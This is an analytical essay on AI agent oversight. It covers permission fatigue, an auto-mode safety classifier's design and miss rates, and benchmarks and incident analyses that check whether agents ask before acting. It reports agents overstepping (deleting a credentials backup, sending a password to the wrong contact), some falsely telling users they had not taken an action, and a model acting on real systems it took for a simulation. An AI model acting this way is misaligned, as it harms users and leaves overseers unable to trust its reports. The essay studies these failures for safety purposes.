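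In a more direct test, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

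People describe their own behaviour more favourably. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

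People's attention also depends on the request. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, to delete or to gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected ones. Reading selectively is sensible if the request makes the danger visible, but it doesn't help when a harmful action looks like an ordinary build command.

Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files by wiping drives, overwriting source code or leaking passwords. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request did not give enough information to judge the action. Some reports involved both problems. Where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, 40% of the harm was at least partly permanent. People are more likely to report dramatic failures, so the reports are useful for understanding how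 approval fails but not for estimating how often it does.

Letting users set rules in advance may not solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared approval of every action, review by a model, and four standing rules written by the user. All participants supervised the same simulated day of an agent's work. Salerno and colleagues report that, among 113 participants, the standing rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and that a person had explicitly approved the action in most cases of overreach. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they still received requests that the rules could have prevented.

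### One dangerous request among many

The tester experiment makes it possible to estimate how routine requests reduce protection. Suppose a session has $n$ requests, one of which is dangerous and equally likely to come at any point. The user catches it 17% of the time if it is among the first 50 requests and 5% of the time after that. For sessions of at least 50 requests, the average chance of catching it is

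$$\frac{50 \times 0.17 + (n - 50) \times 0.05}{n} = 0.05 + \frac{6}{n}.$$

| Requests in the session | Chance of catching the dangerous one | Dangerous actions approved in 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17% | 830 |
| 100 | 11% | 890 |
| 200 | 8% | 920 |
| 500 | 6.2% | 938 |

The extra requests are harmless, but answering them makes the user less likely to notice a harmful one. Each case sent to a person affects how well they handle the next, as with the simulated experts who tired over a long run of images.

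Most actions are harmless. In the February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. Someone who approved every action would therefore see about 124 reversible actions for each irreversible one.

### Letting a classifier review actions

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission requests with a classifier, a language model that reviews actions in the user's place (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). File reads and searches need no review, and neither do edits inside the project, which the user can inspect and reverse later. The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons about it more carefully in a second check.

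The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could have planted instructions.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, sometimes by asking the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval. Anthropic published these error rates:

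| Test | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, in 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, in 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up proposed code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

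In the later experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it had allowed. In a separate test with synthetic attacks, the safety company Apollo Research helped Anthropic find weaknesses, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic fixed them.

Evidence from actual use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

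The earlier calculation helps explain why auto mode blocks actions instead of passing them to the user. A classifier with these error rates would flag 83% of dangerous actions and raise about two false alarms in a session with 500 actions. Blocking every flagged action would stop 83% of the dangerous ones, while sending flagged actions to a user who caught 17% of dangerous ones would stop only 0.83 × 0.17 = 14%. A user who saw just two or three requests in a session would probably read them more carefully than the testers did, but Anthropic reports no test of this.

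Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, while some other configurations, such as the one for health data, still started with manual approval. The February figures therefore describe habits people formed under a different default.

### Whether agents ask when they should

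If the harness doesn't require approval, protection depends on the agent recognising that it should ask. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 516 tasks in simulated everyday apps, such as those for shopping, email and payments. In 102 of the tasks, the agent could finish without asking but should get confirmation first, for instance because an item's price has gone up. A language model plays the user and reveals only specified information. To pass, the agent must complete the task and ask every required question.

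With the better of two harnesses, Qwen 3.7 Max passed 67.7% of the confirmation tasks, GLM 5.1 66.7%, Claude Opus 4.7 60.8% and GPT-5.5 58.8%. On tasks that required noticing missing information, Qwen passed only 33.3% and GLM 36.3%. Asking for confirmation may have been easier because the instructions in some tasks specified when to ask or hinted at a problem. Across all tasks, including those that combined several kinds of gap, the best agent passed 48.6%.

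Much of the difficulty came from the need to ask. GPT-5.5 passed 41.8% of all tasks normally and completed 78.1% when it had the user's answers from the start. But the scoring doesn't penalise unnecessary questions, so an agent could ask for approval at every step without lowering its score. The results therefore show how often agents fail to make a necessary request, but give little indication of how many unnecessary ones a real user would have to answer.

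*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with approval requests switched off, so that only their own judgement could make them stop. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. Each task has 32 wordings, which differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target and how much damage a mistake could do. An agent oversteps if it acts on the wrong object or does more than the task requires.

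| Harness and model | Acted correctly | Overstepped | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

In every configuration, agents overstepped in most of the runs where they acted (55.8% to 67.8%). How precisely the user described the target mattered most. When the user named it exactly, 67.9% of the actions were correct, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest descriptions.

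Agents acted about as often when a mistake could spread through a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Under the value-of-information rule, they would ask more often as the stakes rise. Ji and colleagues suggest that agents have an obvious question to ask when a target is vague, but not when an instruction is clear but dangerous. This fits the AM-Bench finding that agents seldom ask about constraints the user has left out.

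Two of the three models were small and dated from 2025, so current agents may do better. The benchmark also accepts only one correct action per task, so some of the actions it counts as overstepping may be defensible. But agents also overstep in simple cases. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a user asked four agents to tidy a folder that contained two junk files and a backup of login credentials, and three of them deleted the backup.

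### Approving each action or watching the work

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that people must stay involved in security decisions. Instructions are often imprecise, and a model can't infer a preference that the user never expressed. A model that checks another model may be vulnerable to the same attacks. They found that 15 of 21 agent products asked for approval during the work, and that none relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. Their survey ended in April 2026. Claude Code's auto mode, which does perform such a check, became the default after that.

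Wang and colleagues are right that only the user can say what the user wants, but clicking "approve" may not express it. They themselves describe frequent approval as a heavy burden that turns users into "OK-button machines". When 86% of testers accept a clearly dangerous command, their consent is poor evidence of their intentions.

In the February study, Anthropic argues against requiring approval of every action, because such rules would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. It thinks people should instead be able to see what the agent is doing and intervene. Many people already work this way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents, and 52.3% said they checked the result after the agent finished.

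A person watching an agent may need several seconds to understand a command that deletes a folder immediately. They also can't rely on the agent to alert them. In 68% of the reports for which Zhong and colleagues could determine the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Reviewing the work at the end may reveal the damage, but repairing it requires a backup.

The choice therefore depends largely on whether an action can be undone, and software can make more actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. It asks for permission during the work only when the agent tries to access sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS and needed less input from the user. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed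 the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three.

This makes it largely unnecessary to approve ordinary file edits, but it cannot recall an email or a leaked password, and it does not cover changes to live services. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping a person in the loop for systems that control deployment, traffic and capacity, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

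## Do the assumptions of the regret theorems hold in deployed systems?

Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent can stay almost as safe as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. The proof applies to a coding agent or a fraud router only if that system meets six assumptions about the mentor, the task and the agent. Routers for classifiers can meet most of them at least approximately. Agents built on language models mostly don't, and the biggest problem is that they often treat an unfamiliar situation as an ordinary one.

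### A mentor who is available, consistent and safe

The theorems assume that the mentor answers every question immediately and follows a fixed policy, but they don't assume that the policy is safe. If the mentor is dangerous, the guarantee means little. Suppose each of the mentor's decisions carries a 1-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe. The mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe for a million rounds is then about $e^{-100}$, so every agent has almost zero regret, even one that acts at random. For high-stakes work, Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe. They suggest that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use the agent at all.

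The proposed mentors are a doctor who supervises AI doctors and a driver who can take over a robotic vehicle in an emergency. A doctor with a manageable caseload fits the assumption fairly well. The driver fits it less well, because in the model the world pauses until the mentor answers, but real traffic keeps moving.

Users who approve an agent's actions fit the assumption of a fixed mentor policy badly. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command, and testers refused less often the more requests they had already answered. Answering requests therefore changed how they responded, which a fixed policy rules out. The testers were also judging actions the agent had proposed, whereas a mentor in the theorems chooses the action without first seeing a proposal. Asking users what they would do might make them think harder, but it would take more of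 their time.

Some experiments now vary the quality of the adviser. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) includes one task where the adviser is a nearly optimal controller and another where it is a weak controller steering a simulated aircraft and failure is catastrophic. With an adviser like the second, asking more often would not make an agent safe.

### Telling unfamiliar situations from familiar ones

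The agent in the theorems measures how far the current situation is from its recorded cases and asks for help if the distance is too large. Plaut and colleagues point out that a detector of unusual inputs could supply this distance. But the guarantee holds only if situations that the detector places close together are also alike in which actions are safe.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) showed how this can fail in CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, so an agent could succeed by heading right and ignoring the coin. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent went straight past it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent has learned a goal that matches the intended one only in training. In the paper's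 setup, the agent could ask a second agent, which had trained on the test levels, what move to make next.

Trinh and colleagues first had the agent ask whenever its action probabilities showed high uncertainty. The agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin. Any asking was better than none, but rules based on action probabilities did significantly worse than asking at random at the same rate. A detector of unusual observations did about as well as asking at random.

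Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies directly on the test levels to find out how much room for improvement remained. Both did far better than the earlier methods, and their patterns of asking suggested why those methods had failed. The policy that received the game's image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the first agent's internal features. It asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and tended to ask near ledges, where coins often were. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all, since its position had never mattered for reward.

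This is worse than a badly chosen threshold. Two scenes that differ only in where the coin is have zero distance between them in these features, but the right moves are different. Local generalization would then require that copying a move from one scene to the other cause no loss, but copying it does cause a loss.

### YRC-Bench

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to 19 environments in a benchmark called YRC-Bench ("yield and request control"). A novice agent masters a set of training tasks and then faces changed ones. The three grid mazes get larger, the eleven video games get harder, and the five tasks for a simulated robot arm use objects with new shapes and colours. At every step, a coordination policy decides whether the novice or an expert makes the next move, so the novice can also regain control.

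Developers must choose this policy without access to the expert or the changed tasks, so Danesh and colleagues simulate the change on the training tasks. A novice with less training stands in for the novice, and the fully trained novice stands in for the expert. They set each method's threshold in this simulation, then test it on the real change. The score is the task reward minus a penalty for each step the expert controls, combined over a range of penalties.

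The study compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies across 19 environments. Some methods asked for help when the novice's action probabilities showed low confidence, some when a detector called Deep SVDD classified the input as unusual, and others at random. No method performed best in more than three environments. Asking at random, at a rate tuned in the simulation, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Confidence rules did significantly better than the detector in 10 environments.

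To estimate the best achievable score, Danesh and colleagues trained policies on the changed tasks with the expert present. Simple uncertainty rules nearly matched these policies in a maze with a locked door, a maze with a lava crossing and a climbing game, but they fell well short on the robot tasks. The table shows by how much even the weakest of the specially trained policies outscored the best practical method.

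| Robot task | Lead of the policy trained on the changed task |
|---|---|
| Packing boxes | 13.7% |
| Separating piles | 20.9% |
| Assembling kits | 30.7% |
| Putting blocks in a bowl | 35.1% |
| Stacking a pyramid | 40.3% |

Some of this gap is unavoidable, because developers can't train an agent on the surprises it will meet. Danesh and colleagues attribute the gap to the simplicity of the rules. Choosing thresholds with full knowledge of the test conditions helped little in most environments, while switching to the specially trained policies helped substantially in 10. But those policies were more flexible and were also trained on the test tasks, so the comparison doesn't show which advantage mattered. The benchmark also leaves out environments where they could not build a good simulation of the change, which probably makes the practical methods look better than they are.

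Detection works better when developers know what to look for. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained agents to recognise states they could not escape alone, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off the table. These agents needed fewer interventions than earlier ones. But a person could put the object back, so the agents could make such mistakes and learn from them.

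*Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) tests a simulated robot that can switch to specialist controllers for two known changes in body weight or fall back on its ordinary controller. When friction changed instead, the robot fell back 99% of the time and lost almost no performance. When a change to the gears crippled it, the robot switched to a specialist 54% of the time, but this did not help.

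### Warning signs that language models pass over

Language-model agents usually have no explicit record of familiar situations, so researchers test whether they stop when something doesn't fit. For AgentAbstain, Liu and colleagues used an automated pipeline to generate 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is sound, and the other has a single change that should make the agent refuse or ask. In one faulty task, a document's data gives its version as 2024, but the official registry lists 2025. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks in a pair correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero.

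The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, models passed 80.6% of the sound tasks but stopped correctly on only 59.1% of the faulty ones. The average score was 67% when the agent lacked a necessary tool and 28% when its sources conflicted. When the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures to stop came after the agent had received the warning sign in a tool's output.

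Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than their predecessors, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at stopping. The newest models in the test date from spring 2026, so current models may do better. The best agents on HiL-Bench now pass about 80% of tasks, but those agents are told that a helpful person is available and that they should ask.

Other tests suggest how agents miss such signs. In an example from *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), an agent tries to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the screen stays on a chat with Mike Chen. The agent assumes the switch worked and sends Mark's password to Mike. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examined 900 runs and found that models often replaced a missing item with a plausible alternative. This substitution makes the situation look familiar before any check for unfamiliarity could help. In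 *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), some agents in a grid puzzle with hidden rules kept an early guess even after conditions changed.

A real case from 2026 shows the same failure over a much longer run. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic analyses security tests whose instructions told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, encountered many signs of the connection but mostly attributed them to an elaborate simulation.

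Anthropic later showed separate copies of the same model the tool outputs from the run, one at a time and without the preceding context. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems, whereas during the run the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The comparison is not quite fair, because the copies had to answer a direct question. The 79% figure also doesn't prove that the copies could tell real outputs from simulated ones, since a model that called every output real would have scored 100%. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the model's misjudgement came mainly from the context it had built up, not from a lack of knowledge.

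Anthropic also paused the run at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers soon after it committed to its plan, but almost never did so several hundred actions later. In the theorems, by contrast, the distance between two situations does not depend on the agent's earlier reasoning.

The other models made different mistakes. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and stopped when it realised its error. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. So detecting an unfamiliar fact is not enough if the agent misjudges what the fact means for its task. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the lowest rates of this biased reasoning so far.

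A separate check may help if it doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. Anthropic found that one set of monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted that reasoning too. The auto-mode classifier, which does not receive the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

These results do not support a general assumption that agents recognise unfamiliar situations. The assumption is most plausible when developers know which changes to expect and the detector's features include whatever makes those changes dangerous.

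### A mentor whose policy is simple enough to learn

The agent must also know a set of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn from limited data. This is plausible for a narrow task with written rules, such as approving refunds below a certain amount. It is much less plausible when the mentor is a user supervising open-ended work, because nobody can write down a set that simple and be sure it contains the user's policy.

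Even a large set of policies may not contain the mentor's policy. The theorems treat the mentor's action as a function of the situation the agent observes. No such function exists if the mentor also reacts to things the agent cannot observe, as doctors do when they meet a patient, or if two reviewers with different habits take turns answering.

A large set of policies also makes the algorithm impractical. Plaut and colleagues replace an infinite set of VC dimension $d$ with at most $(41/\varepsilon)^d$ representative policies, and the agent keeps a weight for each. For a million rounds in one dimension, they choose $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. A single cutoff ($d = 1$) then needs up to 410,000 policies, which a computer can handle, but with $d = 10$ and the same $\varepsilon$, the limit is about $10^{56}$. For now, the assumption is realistic only for simple policies, though a faster algorithm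 might change that. Plaut and colleagues list running time as an open question.

### Learning from every answer

The theorems assume that each answer either improves the agent's default policy or becomes a permanent record that the agent can consult later. This assumption can hold for a deferral system that updates as it works, but not for one that trains only once.

The weights of a deployed language model normally stay fixed until the next release. An answer can still affect the model's behaviour while it remains in the conversation, but this effect may fade. Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with a reminder of which systems the task covered. The model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the latest message. It stopped in 55% with one turn in between and 40% with three, and it never stopped without a reminder. These reminders were not replies to a question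 from the model, but they show that the effect of a clear instruction can fade within a few turns.

If an agent never learns, nothing lowers its query rate or its risk per round, so even a small risk adds up over a long run.

Developers can make up for fixed weights by storing answers outside the model and having the system look them up before each action. Permission settings are already a crude version of this. When a user tells a coding agent to stop asking about shell commands, the setting applies that answer to every later shell command, however different. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, by contrast, would reuse an answer only in a similar situation.

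### A horizon long enough for questions to become rare

Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can become self-sufficient, but not that it will do so within a useful time. Over the 1,881 actions of the Mythos 5 run, which is long for a single task, their bound on the query rate is about 15% with one dimension and 71% with ten, ignoring constants and logarithms. Language models represent situations internally with thousands of numbers, and with 1,000 dimensions the bound is still 99% after a billion rounds.

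A company could lengthen the horizon by combining records from all its users. A million sessions of 500 actions each would bring the rate for one dimension below 1%. But those users are different mentors with different preferences, so the combined run would not have a consistent mentor. The assumption is realistic for a router with a few confidence levels and thousands of cases a day, but not for one person's agent.

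### Following the rule for asking

The algorithm is programmed to ask whenever the distance exceeds the threshold, and a deferral router works the same way. How often a language model asks, however, depends on its training. The model that Li, Wu and Meng trained with a reward for only the final answer asked for clarification on fewer than one in ten ambiguous requests.

Recognising a risk may not change what a model does. When Anthropic inserted evidence that the environment was real at one point in the Mythos 5 run, the share of reruns in which the model said it was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Telling the model plainly that it was connected to the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22% of reruns the model then looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

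Liu and colleagues also found that models were barely more cautious when a task had consequences. Models refused or asked a question in 63% of faulty tasks that involved changing something and 62% of those that only involved providing information. In 2.6% of the faulty tasks, the agent took the critical action and then told the user that it had not.

Fixed rules in the harness can force a question before listed actions, but they don't replace a general check for unfamiliar situations.

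### Do worst-case bounds overstate the difficulty?

A defender of the theorems can reply that the bounds describe the worst case and that ordinary work is much more repetitive. Suppose a support agent's requests fall into 1,000 clusters, each narrower than the distance threshold. The distance check then triggers about one question per cluster, plus extra ones when the agent proposes an action the mentor has not taken in that cluster. Over a million rounds, the query rate could be about 0.1%, no matter how many dimensions describe a request.

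Results on CoinRun give this reply some support. The policy that took the game's image as input asked for help in at most 11.4% of steps and did better than the agent it was asking. In three YRC-Bench environments, simple confidence rules did nearly as well as the specially trained policies. Real tasks can therefore require far fewer questions than the worst case.

But the CoinRun policy had trained on the test levels, so it had learned where help was useful. Without that training, the methods Trinh and colleagues tested were no better than asking at random. New clusters also keep appearing in real work. If one request in 100 is unlike anything before it, a safe agent has to ask for help on 1% of requests indefinitely.

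The bounds are also optimistic in assuming that the distances are meaningful. They don't account for an agent that mistakes a real system for a simulation. The defender is probably right that a well-designed agent would need fewer questions than the bounds suggest, but this does not make existing agents safer. A direct test would be to run the algorithm on recorded work, have real people answer its questions, and count both the questions and the mistakes.

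### What carries over

Even without the guarantee, it is still useful to have an agent follow a default policy and ask for help when a separate check finds the situation unfamiliar. Pearson's second method for fraud detection works this way, sending unfamiliar cases straight to a person. The proof also separates the number of mistakes from the harm each one does. Developers who cannot measure how similar situations are can still limit that harm by making actions reversible, as YoloFS does for file changes.

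The impossibility result shows that an agent that rarely asks can be almost certain to fail if the right action follows no pattern from one situation to the next. Unstated company rules can lack such a pattern. For example, an agent in AM-Bench that learns which records one client considers private has learned little about which ones the next client does. Developers who claim that their agent can safely stop asking should be able to explain what pattern it relies on.

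Numerical regret bounds are informative for a smaller class of systems, those that route cases among a few experts and make only repairable errors. Saketos and colleagues' bound of about 1,450 over 100,000 queries is small enough to be useful in practice if the expert is always right and the model's accuracy at each confidence level stays the same.

| Assumption | Deferral classifier | Language-model agent | Verdict |
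|---|---|---|---|
| The mentor is available, consistent and safe | Often, if experts have enough time | Rarely, if users approve many requests | Depends on the workload |
| The agent recognises unfamiliar situations | Partly, for expected kinds of change | Unreliably, especially late in a long run | Not safe to assume |
| The mentor's policy is in a known, learnable set | Plausible for simple rules | No known set for open-ended work | Realistic only for narrow tasks |
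| The agent learns from every answer | Yes, if it updates during operation | Not in its weights, and answers can lose their effect | Requires a lasting record |
| The horizon is long enough | Yes, with few options and many cases | Not for a single user, unless the work is repetitive | Fails in high dimensions |
| The agent follows the rule for asking | Yes, the router computes it | Only where other software enforces it | Holds if the rule is outside the model |
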